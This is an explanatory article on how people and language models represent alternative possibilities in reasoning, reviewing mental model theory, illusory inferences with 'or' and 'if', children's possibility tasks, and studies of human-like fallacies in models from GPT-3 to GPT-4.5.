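# How language models represent alternative possibilities when they reason

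## What would it mean to reason with only a few possibilities?

Many everyday sentences leave more than one possibility open. A possibility, or case, is one way things could be that fits everything stated so far. For example, "the keys are in the kitchen or in the car" gives the listener two places to keep in mind. Words such as "if", "might" and "not" also leave several possibilities open, though less obviously. In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows from the premises only if it holds in every possibility. If it holds in only some, it may well be true, but the premises do not establish it.

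Psychologists have long argued that people don't consider every possibility when they reason. According to the influential theory of mental models, people picture only a few possibilities, and even those incompletely. As a result, they do well on most problems, but on certain others they make the same mistakes as one another, with great confidence.

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They learned to do this from an enormous quantity of human writing, and people now ask them questions full of "or", "if" and "might". Whether they also work from a few incomplete possibilities matters in practice, because developers often check these systems by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. When that text mentions only one of three possibilities, the system may have overlooked the other two or dealt with them without writing anything down.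 The psychological theories are precise enough to test this question in experiments, and researchers can compare the results with decades of data on human errors.

### Leaving out what is false

Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist at Princeton, began to develop the theory of mental models around 1970. A mental model represents one possibility. The theory's main assumption is that people save working memory by representing what is true and omitting what is false. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) call this the principle of truth in *Illusory inferences*. People represent only the possibilities in which a sentence is true, and within each possibility, only the parts of the sentence that are true there. A fully explicit model also records what is false in the possibility. In the table below, semicolons separate possibilities.

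| Sentence | Mental models | Fully explicit models |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A with B | A with B |
| A or B, or both | A; B; A with B | A without B; B without A; A with B |
| If A then B | A with B; … | A with B; B without A; neither A nor B |

With "and", both parts are true in the only possibility, so people omit nothing. With "or", people list the right number of possibilities, but the first entry contains A and nothing about B, so they easily lose track of the fact that B is false there. (If "or" rules out both being true, the lists are the same without the last entry.) With "if", people picture the one possibility in which both parts hold. The three dots stand for an implicit model, a placeholder for further possibilities that the reasoner has not spelled out. People omit what is false, but they represent a true negative statement, such as "There was no king", like any other true statement.

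"Implicit" has a second use in AI research, where "implicit reasoning" means computation inside a network that does not appear in its text. "Unwritten reasoning" is a clearer name for that. Such reasoning may be complete in every detail, unlike an implicit model, which the reasoner has not worked out at all.

Thinking of possibilities beyond the first takes effort. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, review experiments in which Barrouillet and his colleagues asked children what the rule "if you wear a white shirt then you wear green trousers" allows. Eight- and nine-year-olds tended to list one possibility, a white shirt with green trousers. Eleven- and twelve-year-olds also listed wearing neither. Most children didn't list the third possibility, green trousers without a white shirt, until they were about fourteen. A child's working memory capacity predicted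 the number of possibilities listed better than age did. Adults reason faster and more accurately when the premises require one mental model than when they require several.

The theory has changed since 1999. Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2024), in *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning*, now distinguish intuitive models, which contain only what is true, from deliberative models, which people build using working memory and which can correct the errors of intuition. They also no longer judge reasoning by standard logic. From "there is a triangle or a star, or both", most people infer that there may be a triangle. Standard logics of possibility reject this inference, because the sentence would also be true if a triangle were impossible and there was a star. Anyone who scores a language model on such items has to decide beforehand which answer counts as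 right, and a model that makes the inference has not necessarily missed a possibility.

### The king and the ace

Suppose exactly one of two statements about a hand of cards is true. One is "if there is a king, there is an ace". The other is "if there is not a king, there is an ace". Is there an ace in the hand?

Most people think the hand must contain an ace, since there seems to be one either way. Checking the four possible hands gives a different result. A conditional is usually treated as false only when its if-part is true and its then-part is false.

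| Hand | "If king, then ace" | "If no king, then ace" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | true | true | no |
| King, no ace | false | true | yes |
| No king, ace | true | true | no |
| Neither | true | false | yes |

There is no ace in the hand, whichever conditional is false. The reasoner's mental models of the two statements are a hand with a king and an ace and a hand with an ace and no king, but the premises exclude both and allow two other hands. Errors of this kind are called illusory inferences, which are invalid conclusions that seem compelling because the reasoner left out some possibilities or represented them incompletely. Johnson-Laird found the first one by accident, when his computer program for the theory rejected a conclusion that looked obviously correct to him. He searched the program for a bug, then worked the problem by hand and saw that the program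 was right.

In the first of three experiments by Johnson-Laird and Savary, sixteen Princeton students without training in logic wrote down what they thought followed from each of four problems, two illusory and two controls of similar length. The illusory problems joined two statements with "or else" and added that there was a king in the hand. Every student drew the illusory conclusion on both. On the controls, 88% answered one correctly and 100% answered the other correctly. The students were about as confident when wrong (4.4 on a five-point scale) as when right (4.3).

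Twenty visitors to a puzzle page on the web took part in the second experiment, which used the wording "one is true and one is false". Fifteen said that there was an ace, five said that there might or might not be, and nobody gave the answer in the table above. Fifteen of the twenty answered the control problem correctly. Johnson-Laird and Savary concede that they had no control over who took part or how they worked, though access to pencil, paper and logic textbooks should, if anything, have helped.

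People may understand "if" differently from the experimenters and then reason well. This objection has some force, because Johnson-Laird's own later theory changes the correct answer to the card problem. Johnson-Laird and colleagues now take the denial of "if there's a circle then there's a triangle" to be "if there's a circle then there's not a triangle". Applied to the king and the ace, this reading leaves all four hands possible, so the correct answer becomes "there may or may not be an ace". The popular answer, that there is an ace, is wrong on either reading. But a language model that answers "may or may not" should be scored differently from one that says there is an ace, and a test that marks every answer except "no ace" as an illusion would score them the same.

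The third experiment avoided the dispute because its problems contained no conditionals. Forty Princeton students learned that only one of two assertions was true. The first was that Albert or Betty, or both, were present, and the second was that Charlie or Betty, or both, were present. They also learned that Albert and Charlie were absent. 85% concluded that Betty was present, but that would make both assertions true, contradicting the premise that only one was. On a control problem with the same two assertions, 98% were correct. On two further illusions, which used "or" to mean one but not both, 63% and 68% drew the wrong conclusion.

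Another suggestion, from the psychologist Lance Rips, was that people read a chain of conditionals joined by "or else" as a programmer would, moving to the second condition only when the first one fails. On that reading, it does follow that there is an ace. The suggestion deserves more weight for language models than for Princeton students, because the models have trained on a lot of computer code. But the wording "one is true and one is false" rules out this reading, as do problems that use only "or".

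The most useful design for what follows keeps the premises fixed and varies only the question. In one example, people are told that one of these statements is true and the other is false: "There is a king or an ace, or both" and "There is a queen and an ace." When asked whether there could be a queen and an ace together, nearly everyone says yes, which is wrong because a queen and an ace would make both statements true. Nearly everyone also says yes when asked whether there could be a king and an ace, and this time they are right. Both questions have the same premises, so confusing premises cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

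Warning people that the problems are tricky does little to prevent the illusions. In a small follow-up to the first experiment, Bonnie Meyer asked people to think aloud and gave some of them this warning. Those who were warned slowed down, repeated the premises and sometimes said they suspected it was all too easy, but they gave the same wrong answer. People do better when they are prompted to consider what is false. Johnson-Laird and Savary cite experiments in which the illusions became less frequent when people read that only one premise was *false*, or when they first had to produce examples that would make the premises false. Yang and Johnson-Laird taught people to check each conclusion against both combinations, the first premise true with the second false and then the reverse. After that, the illusory problems, which involved "all", "some" and "none", were no harder than the control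 problems.

The same sort of instruction helps less with plain disjunctions. Seventeen Princeton students answered questions about which sweets they could have, and halfway through, some of them learned to check whether their answer respected both the truth of one premise and the falsity of the other. Their accuracy on illusory questions rose from 13% to 38%, while the other students' accuracy fell from 16% to 8%. An earlier online version showed no benefit, probably because participants did not follow the instructions closely. Asking questions that could be answered only by combining both premises also improved accuracy in problems about simple properties (78% correct against 61%), but not in problems about who stands in front of whom, which allow far more arrangements.

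### One outcome taken for fact

Adults who get the ace problem wrong still picture two hands, but work on young children has led to the claim that a reasoner may picture only one outcome and forget that it was a guess. In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020), Leahy and Carey distinguish two ways of representing something undecided, such as where a ball will come out of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Someone using a modal representation considers both left and right and mentally marks each as something that might happen. The alternative is a minimal representation of possibility, in which the person simulates one outcome, such as the ball coming out on the left, and adds it to their picture of the world as a fact, with nothing to mark it as merely possible. Leahy and Carey propose that children under about four have only the minimal kind.

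Results from the tube task give this idea some support. Children of two and a half trying to catch the ball nearly always cover only one exit, so they miss half the time. By age four, most cover both exits from the first trial. In another task, an experimenter shows a child a toy lion and a toy tiger, then hides one of them in a box. When asked whether they know which one is in the box, three- to five-year-olds usually say yes and name one.

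The clearest evidence comes from a task in which a child chooses between containers. One prize goes into a single chest and another goes into one of a pair, but the child can't see which of the pair. The child may then open one chest. The single chest is certain to hold a prize, so a child who understands that either chest in the pair might be empty should choose it. A child who assumes the second prize is in a particular chest believes that two chests hold prizes, and should choose the single chest half the time. A child choosing at random would pick it a third of the time. *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) reports results from this task and two variants, run online with three groups of twenty-four three-year-olds.

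In the basic task, the children took the single chest 62% of the time. A child who attends to only one side of the stage would produce a similar figure, so another group had to throw one chest away and keep the contents of the rest. Children who attend to one side at random should discard a member of the pair about half the time, and random choice would give 67%. The children discarded a member of the pair 89% of the time, as expected if each child took a particular member of the pair to be empty. The third group threw a chest away and then picked one of the two that remained. A child who understands "might" should still prefer the single chest, but when the single chest and one of the pair were left, the children chose the single chest 51% of the time, which is chance level.

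The 62% in the basic task is higher than the predicted half. Leahy and colleagues explain this as a mixture of four in five children who commit to a guess and one in five who understands the situation (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6). Individual children's scores fitted this mixture closely and did not fit a rival mixture of random choosers and perfect ones. A similar check would be useful for language models, because a model that is right 60% of the time on some type of problem may be right about 60% of the time on every item, or always right on a few and guessing on the rest. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by having the model answer the same item repeatedly.

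Researchers dispute whether three-year-olds lack the concept of possibility, and Leahy and colleagues leave open that children have the concept but cannot use it in these tasks. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024), in *Three-year-olds' ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities is limited primarily*, trace the failures mainly to how children represent their possible plans, not how they represent events. Other evidence also suggests that young children can represent alternative possibilities. *Thinking about possibilities*, an overview of the field, describes pupil-size measurements that Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues take to show that fourteen-month-olds represent two exclusive possibilities at once. The overview also offers a more cautious reading, that infants have some access to both possibilities but cannot reason about how they relate. According to *Modal reasoning in non-human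 animals*, three-year-olds succeed when they choose between a container that might yield the object they want and one that certainly will. However, changing the task does not always help. In *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues reproduced a reported success of two-year-olds with four containers, but found that it disappeared with three, which should be easier.

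For language models, the pattern of behaviour matters more than the developmental dispute, because adults sometimes show it too. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe an experiment in which people read that Alex is possibly in Erie, and that if Alex is in Erie, then Eddy is in Fremont. It follows only that Eddy is possibly in Fremont, but about half of the conclusions stated as a fact that Eddy was there. Treating one imagined possibility as if it were the only one can be called a single-case default, whatever its cause.

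Leahy and Carey also explain why the default is hard to detect. A creature that guesses, acts on the guess and guesses again when it fails can search a forest successfully. It will also pass the standard test of reasoning with "or", in which a reward is in one of two cups, one cup is shown to be empty, and the reward must therefore be in the other. The creature keeps its guess if it had picked the full cup and switches if it had picked the empty one. It fails only when it has to hold two possibilities in mind at once, as a waiter does when he forgets whether a customer wanted milk or cream and brings both. So when a language model completes "A or B; not A; therefore B", we learn very little about how it represents "or".

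### What a language model leaves open to inspection

Psychologists infer mental models from answers, response times and spoken reports. Researchers who study language models have answers as well, and two further sources.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. At each layer and each position in the text, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. Researchers can record activations, look in them for traces of particular concepts, and change them to see whether the output changes. They can also read the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. This kind of training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, which might be given for a correct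 final answer.

A model's chain of thought may not be enough to show how many possibilities it considers at once. Johnson-Laird and Savary remark that people who think aloud disclose their broad strategy but not how they get from one step to the next, and a chain of thought may have the same gap. A correct answer can also hide a model's tendency to consider only one possibility at a time. A model that writes down a guess, finds a contradiction, and tries the next guess may reach the right answer without ever having treated two possibilities as open together.

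A language model computes a probability for every candidate next word, but an even split between "left" and "right" doesn't show that it has both possibilities in mind. Leahy and Carey make the same argument about animals and infants whose behaviour follows probabilities. A creature can draw one prediction from remembered frequencies, act on it, and later draw another. Over many trials its behaviour will match the probabilities, even though it never compares two outcomes. A program that picks "left" by a weighted draw and continues the story from there could also be considering only one outcome at a time.

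The psychologists have said little about these systems. Johnson-Laird and colleagues remarked that programs such as GPT-4 mimic simple inferences and cannot be a guide to correct reasoning. Their article, accepted in January 2024, does not test this claim and predates the public release of reasoning models.

### Four hypotheses

Four hypotheses about how a language model represents possibilities lead to different expectations about its answers. The model might represent every possibility in full. It might represent only a few, perhaps leaving out what is false in each. It might settle on one and treat it as fact. Or it might represent none, and choose answers because they resemble what usually follows similar wording.

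| Hypothesis | Typical errors | More possibilities | Premises in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | Occasional slips in no particular direction | Little effect until they exceed the model's capacity | No effect on the answer |
| A few cases | The illusory answers that people give; gaps in lists of possibilities | Steady decline once there are more than a few | Matters if it changes how many stay open at once |
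| Single-case default | "Is" where only "may be" follows | Sharp drop from one to two, then little change in tasks like the chests | The possibility mentioned first may win |
| Matching of wording | Answers that suit a familiar problem with similar phrasing | No effect of its own once length and phrasing are equal | Any unfamiliar order may hurt |

Full enumeration takes much more work as problems grow, because each independent yes-or-no statement doubles the number of combinations. Three statements give 8 combinations and ten give 1,024. Nobody expects people to list them all, but a reasoning model can write out a table of combinations in its chain of thought, which is practical for small problems. A sign that a model is doing this is that illusory problems are no harder for it than their controls.

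A reasoner that considers only a few cases can go wrong in two ways, and its wrong answers can show which. If it skips whole possibilities but represents the others correctly, its mistaken conclusion will still be true in at least one genuine case. Earlier versions of the mental model theory predicted that human errors would be of this kind. If the reasoner leaves out what is false in each case, its conclusion may be true in no genuine case, like the conclusion that there is an ace. The erotetic theory, on which people treat premises as questions and discard candidate answers too early, accounts for many of the same human errors. If language models reason with only a few cases, the order of the premises should matter when it changes how many possibilities a model must hold at once. A model that reads first that there is no triangle, and then that there is a triangle or a star, never has to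 hold more than one possibility, while the opposite order makes it hold three for a while.

The single-case default produces a more distinctive numerical pattern. Suppose the second prize in the chest task is in one of *k* chests instead of one of two. A reasoner who has settled on one of the *k* believes that exactly two chests hold prizes, and so picks the sure one half the time, however large *k* is. A reasoner who chooses at random picks the sure one with probability 1/(*k* + 1), which falls as *k* grows, and a reasoner who keeps the possibilities open always picks it. Text versions of the task are easy to write. The test could be extended to negation with "not both" sentences, which also leave several cases open, though less obviously than "or" sentences do.

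The hardest hypothesis to exclude is that a model matches wording, because matching can produce the same answers as the other hypotheses predict. People fall for illusions, and some of their errors appear in the text that language models learn from. For example, Johnson-Laird and Savary found a professor's attendance rule on the web that joined two conditionals with "or else" where he should have used "and". A model could reproduce the human error without representing any hand of cards. It could also get the king and the ace right because the published puzzle and its solution were in its training data. New subject matter and pairs of questions on identical premises help to rule out both explanations. The remedies tried with people suggest another test. If a model goes wrong because it omits what is false, an instruction to check each premise as false should help it more on illusory problems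 than on controls. It should also help more than an equally long instruction to be careful, which did not help the people in Meyer's study.

Each of the four hypotheses may also be true at one level of a system and false at another. For example, a network's activations might carry traces of several possibilities when its chain of thought mentions only one. Or the chain of thought might list three possibilities when the answer depends only on the first.

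## Do language models make the same mistakes with "or" as people?

The most direct evidence comes from tests based on the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), which Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas published in 2013. They accept Johnson-Laird's idea that people reason by building mental models, but unlike him, they attribute the errors to people taking in several alternatives at first and then discarding some too early. The theory is precise enough to run as a computer program, so researchers can generate any number of new problems and calculate which mistake the theory predicts a person will make on each.

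### How an alternative gets lost

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a card game. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have the queen and another player the jack, while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. But in the human data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people say that Mary must have one.

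According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about which situation they are in, the one with Mary's ace and somebody's king or the one with John's queen and somebody's jack. They then treat the second premise as the strongest possible answer to that question. Formally, the reasoner counts how many basic statements each alternative shares with the new premise and keeps only the alternatives with the highest count. Mary's alternative contains a king, which a preliminary step matches with Sally's king. John's alternative contains no king, so the reasoner discards it, although nothing in the premises contradicts it. That leaves only Mary's alternative, which includes an ace.

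PyETR, an open-source program for the theory, carries out these steps and returns a single situation, in which Mary has the ace and Sally has the king. The user has to mark which terms are "at issue", here the ace and the king because both words appear again after the first premise. The theory has no rule for identifying these terms from ordinary English, so the user has some freedom in setting up a problem.

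The same procedure usually gives the right answer. A reasoner treats "If there is an ace, there is a king" as a question with two possible answers, either an ace with a king or no ace. "There is an ace" matches the first answer, so the reasoner validly concludes that there is a king. A reasoner can also avoid the mistake about Mary by asking more questions before taking in the second premise. Asking whether Sally has a king in John's alternative too splits that alternative into a version with Sally's king and a version without. The version with Sally's king fits the second premise, so Mary's ace is no longer certain. Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that someone who asks such a yes-or-no question about every basic statement will reason in line with classical logic. However, this means listing the possibilities in full, which takes effort and which people tend to avoid.

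The theory treats the "or" premise as a question and the simple premise as its answer, so it predicts fewer errors when the simple premise comes first. Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences: disjunctions, indefinites, and the erotetic theory of reasoning*, tested this on two groups of 120 people recruited online. One group read problems such as this one: a hand holds either an ace and a queen or a king and a ten, and it holds a king. Between 90% and 94% drew the predicted invalid conclusion, in this example that there is a ten. In the group that read the premises in reverse order, 81% to 84% did. On control problems, the first group gave invalid answers only 13% to 14% of the time, and order made no significant difference. Order therefore has a modest effect on people's errors, and most people make the mistake either way. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that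 many people in the second group mentally restored the usual order.

### The first tests, on GPT-3 to GPT-4

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, were the first to apply the theory to language models. In March 2023, they gave three OpenAI models 61 problems from a book on the theory. The problems covered probability and decision-making as well as "or". Some were well-known puzzles, and a few of these were reworded in case the models had seen the originals in training. In one condition, they asked the model what followed from the premises. In the other, they gave it the conclusion that the theory predicts people will draw and asked whether it followed.

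| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked what follows | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Predicted fallacy when asked what follows | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Correct when asked about the predicted conclusion | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Accepted the predicted fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |

The second row, which attracted the most attention, shows that GPT-4 produced nearly twice as many of the predicted fallacies as GPT-3, a statistically significant difference. But GPT-4 also gave more correct answers and made almost none of the errors that the theory does not predict. If each answer falls into only one category, these unpredicted errors fell from 26% of answers in GPT-3 to 2% in GPT-4. When the models only had to accept or reject a conclusion, the number of fallacies hardly changed.

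Some of the models' answers look just like people's. GPT-4 was told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. It was also told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. It wrongly concluded that Jane is looking at the TV. In the original experiment with problems of this kind, only 10% of people answered correctly.

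A rise from 18% to 34% is only about ten more problems out of 61. The scoring was also uneven, since a correct answer counted even when the reasoning was nonsense. When a model's answer implied the predicted conclusion without mentioning it, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica asked a follow-up question on that topic, which may have prompted some of the fallacies.

They also tried to prevent the fallacies by telling the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives, and compared this with a plain instruction to reason step by step. With GPT-3.5, the special instruction removed 14 of 17 fallacies and the plain one removed 4. With GPT-4, the special instruction removed 7 of 19 and the plain one removed 8. If GPT-4's errors came from dropping alternatives, the special instruction should have worked better than the plain one, but it did not.

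### 383 new problems and 38 models

Richardson and colleagues, including Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, replaced the hand-picked problems with generated ones. Their program started from a few templates, such as "if it rains, it's wet", and altered them at random by adding statements, negating them or replacing a name with "some" or "all". It kept adding premises until the problem was the right size and the theory predicted a single definite conclusion that was invalid. The program produced 400 problems, and the researchers removed 17 that did not meet these conditions.

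They then put each of the remaining 383 in one of twelve invented settings, so that a model could not rely on remembered puzzles or on knowledge of the world. In one example, an alchemist knows that either cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. A reasoner who drops the first alternative will conclude that the mercury affects spirits. In each prompt, they asked the model what followed and told it that possibly nothing did.

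The 38 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newest date from early 2025. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each answer into logical notation without seeing the premises. A logic program then checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicted that people would accept it. An answer that was both invalid and predicted counted as a human-like fallacy. The main measure, the fallacy rate, is the share of invalid answers that were human-like fallacies.

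Richardson and colleagues compared each model's fallacy rate with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Higher-rated models tended to have higher fallacy rates. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.360 (p = 0.0265). The fallacy rate also rose with the estimated computing power used in training, which was available for 19 models (correlation 0.489, p = 0.0334). The rating had almost no correlation with correctness (Pearson correlation 0.004, p = 0.981). The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%.

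### What the fallacy rate measures

We can't infer much from the 40.6% figure about how well these models reason in general, because the set contains only problems on which the theory predicts an error. It also has no control problems of the same length and style, so the study of 38 models can't show that the predicted fallacies make these problems any harder. Johnson-Laird and Savary could show that their illusions were special because the same students did well on similar problems.

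The fallacy rate can rise while the number of fallacies falls. Suppose a weak model gets 60 problems out of 100 wrong, 15 of them in the predicted way, and a stronger model gets 30 wrong, 12 of them in the predicted way. The stronger model commits fewer fallacies, but its fallacy rate is 40% instead of 25%. Richardson and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a model's rating and the share of all problems on which it commits a fallacy. Their finding is therefore that when a highly rated model gets one of these problems wrong, its error is somewhat more likely to be the predicted one. A similar change occurred between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when other kinds of error vanished.

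Even this trend is weak. A linear fit on the ratings explains about 13% of the variation in fallacy rate between models. Of the 38 models, 22 come from three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they are not really independent evidence, and the p-value overstates how certain the trend is.

The lack of any link between rating and correctness is more surprising, and the scoring may partly explain it. A conclusion counts as correct if it follows from the premises, so a model can score by repeating a premise or by answering that nothing follows. A weak model that mostly gives such safe answers will do well on this measure, while a stronger model that tries to find an informative conclusion risks being wrong each time. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the problems may have had a ceiling effect, but this is hard to reconcile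 with an average of 40.6%.

The test conditions also did little to encourage the models to check their work. Reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens (pieces of words, so somewhat under two thousand words) for thinking, and in the prompts they published in full, Richardson and colleagues told the model to answer immediately. They excluded a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available at the time, because they could not parse more than a fifth of its answers.

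"Human-like" here means "predicted by the theory". Richardson and colleagues gave the 383 problems to models but not to people, and some of the problems are unlike anything people normally hear. One problem states that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and then that asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts. But a model would give the same answer if it picked the statement that comes up most often. When Richardson and colleagues read through the answers, they noticed that models often fixate on repeated items.

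The theory generally overlaps with mere word matching in this way, because it works by counting what an alternative shares with the next premise. Rewording the second premise so that it means the same but repeats no words from the first would help separate the two. If models still dropped the other alternative, word matching would be a much less likely explanation.

### Changing the order of the premises

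Richardson and colleagues also took the problems on which each model had committed the predicted fallacy and reversed the order of the premises. The share of answers that became correct ranged from 20% to 88% across models, with a median of 39%, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. They regard this as a close parallel to the order effect in people.

This is hard to accept because Richardson and colleagues don't report rerunning the same problems in the original order. Language models often give different answers to the same question. If a model commits a fallacy on some problem half the time, and researchers pick out the occasions when it did, about half of those fallacies will disappear on a second attempt even if the problem hasn't changed. Without the rerun, we can't tell how much the order matters.

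Their significance test doesn't solve the problem. For most models, comparing the number of original fallacies with the number that survived the reversal reproduces the published values almost exactly. The test seems to leave out fallacies that appeared only in the reversed order, so it could show a fall in fallacies but not a rise. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how many of the predicted fallacies each model committed in the original order.

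| Model | Arena rating | Predicted fallacies (estimate, out of 383) | Corrected after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1398 | 25 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 1393 | 110 | 37% |
| o1-mini | 1304 | 2 | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1292 | about 90 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 1068 | 26 | 88% |
| OLMo 7B | 1015 | 11 | 45% |

GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same rating but differ by a factor of more than four. The 50% figure for o1-mini, a reasoning model, comes from one corrected answer out of two.

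The effect is also suspiciously large. Reversing the premises reduced fallacies by a median of 39% in models, compared with roughly a tenth in people (from about 92% to about 82%) in the experiment by Mascarenhas and Koralus. Models may be more sensitive to premise order than people, but run-to-run variation would produce the same pattern.

The one example that Richardson and colleagues print in full adds to the doubt. Its subject changes along with the order, from psychic powers in the original version to engineered organisms in the reversed one. The reversed version also has the same form as the problem about moon 2, with the "either it is or it isn't" premise first. The theory predicts a fallacy for that form too, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed it. So the model Gemma 2 9B went against the theory's prediction when it avoided the fallacy in the reversed version.

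Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found one cleaner example. GPT-4 drew the invalid conclusion in the problem about the ace and queen or the king and ten, but not when the statement that there is a king came first. Only the order of the statements differs between the two versions, but this is a single pair. A convincing test would use many such pairs, run each version several times, and count the fallacies in both orders.

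### Mistakes learned from people

Language models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. They are unlikely to have copied mistakes on the particular puzzles that Richardson and colleagues used, because those puzzles involve made-up things, such as time-bending vital mercury, that nobody has written about. But a model could still have learned the general habit of inferring one half of an alternative from the other.

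Koralus and Wang-Maścianica don't see this as an objection, because in their theory the same procedure produces both correct and incorrect inferences. A model trained mostly on good reasoning would learn the bad inferences along with the good ones, and a model that imitated human common sense better would make more of the fallacies people commit. They did not expect more training on human text to fix this easily.

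If that is right, imitation and dropped alternatives are compatible explanations, because a model may have learned to drop alternatives by imitating people who do. But we can't tell from the errors alone whether it learned the procedure or only its typical results. A network could associate "ace" with "queen" only because the two words were next to each other in the premise. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism, though they mention that stronger models may have trained on more flawed human reasoning, or that training on human ratings may push models towards similar habits.

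It looks less likely that reasoners simply estimate how probable the conclusion is, given the premises, and accept it if the probability is high enough. Bade, Picat and colleagues, in *Alternatives and attention in language and reasoning*, show why this explanation fails for people. The premises "*a* and *b*, or *c*" and "*a*" are together logically equivalent to "*a* and *b*, or *a* and *c*", in which *b* and *c* play exactly the same role. Unless *b* was more probable to begin with, there is no reason to conclude *b* rather than *c*. Yet people conclude *b*, and so do models that commit the predicted fallacy, even when the statements are about imaginary substances. The way the premises group the statements must therefore matter.

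Reasoning models are trained with rewards for correct answers, which may make them less likely to copy error-prone reasoning habits from human text. The estimate of only two fallacies for o1-mini fits this idea. But o1-mini is only one model, and a model can avoid the predicted fallacies and still answer incorrectly.

### What "or" suggests in conversation

People and models who conclude that Mary has an ace may not have made a mistake, but understood "or" differently. The usual suggestion is that "or" means "one but not both", but the conclusion doesn't follow on that reading either. Even if only one of the two alternatives is true as a whole, it could be the one about John, and Sally could still have a king.

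A stronger reading does make the inference valid. Bade and colleagues explain that listeners may take "*a* and *b*, or *c*" to mean either that *a* and *b* are true and *c* is not, or that *c* is true and neither *a* nor *b* is. In the card game, this means that if John's alternative is true, Mary has no ace and no other player has a king. Sally's king then rules out John's alternative, so Mary must have an ace.

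Linguists derive this reading from scalar implicature, the kind of inference in which "some of the guests left" suggests that not all of them did. The listener assumes that the speaker would have made a stronger statement if it had been true.

People seem to make the mistake for both reasons. Bade and colleagues compare the "or" problems with problems like "Some pilot writes poems. John is a pilot. Does John write poems?" The erotetic theory treats "some pilot" as a list of alternatives and predicts the same error, but no known account of implicature makes it valid to conclude that John writes poems. People accept that conclusion about 35% of the time, compared with 80% to 85% for the "or" problems. Mascarenhas and Koralus found a rate of around 40% in an experiment with 977 people that used unfamiliar biological terms. The conversational reading may therefore account for a large part of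 people's errors with "or", but not all of them.

*Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) studied related inferences in GPT-3.5 and a range of open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, using a text version of an experiment with pictures. The prompt describes three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", which always has the same contents as one of the open ones. A child then says something about the mystery box, and the model judges whether the statement is good or bad.

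Suppose each open box holds only a yellow ball, and the child says, "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball." The statement is literally true, but anyone who takes "or" to suggest that both colours are possible will call it bad. In another version, one of the open boxes also holds a blue ball, so blue is possible, but yellow is still certain. People accepted the statement more often in this version, as did GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and two versions of Mixtral.

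Tsvilodub and colleagues compared these inferences from "or" with an ordinary scalar implicature, from "it is possible that the box contains a yellow ball" to "it is not certain". Llama 2 70B and one version of Mixtral reliably drew the inferences from "or" but not the scalar implicature, and people also draw the inferences from "or" more readily. But the models' answers were far from a perfect match for people's. Both models were among the five that did best on control questions, and even those five did worse on the control questions than people in all but one case.

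These results show that models of that generation went beyond the literal meaning of "or" by inferring that both options were open. In the card problem, that inference does not justify the conclusion that Mary has an ace. For that conclusion to follow, the models would have had to infer that no part of the rejected option was true. This is a scalar implicature, the type of inference that the two models mostly failed to draw. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test this stronger reading directly.

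Newer results are similar. In *Neither True nor False* (2026), the models never drew a scalar implicature when they judged sentences without worked examples in the prompt. The highest rate in any condition was 15%, for Llama 3.1 with a chain of thought. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tested whether models could recognise what a speaker implied, and Gemma 3 27B matched people on scalar implicatures, with perfect accuracy. However, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every scalar item right without seeing what the speaker had said, so general expectations about "some" and "all" were enough to answer these items.

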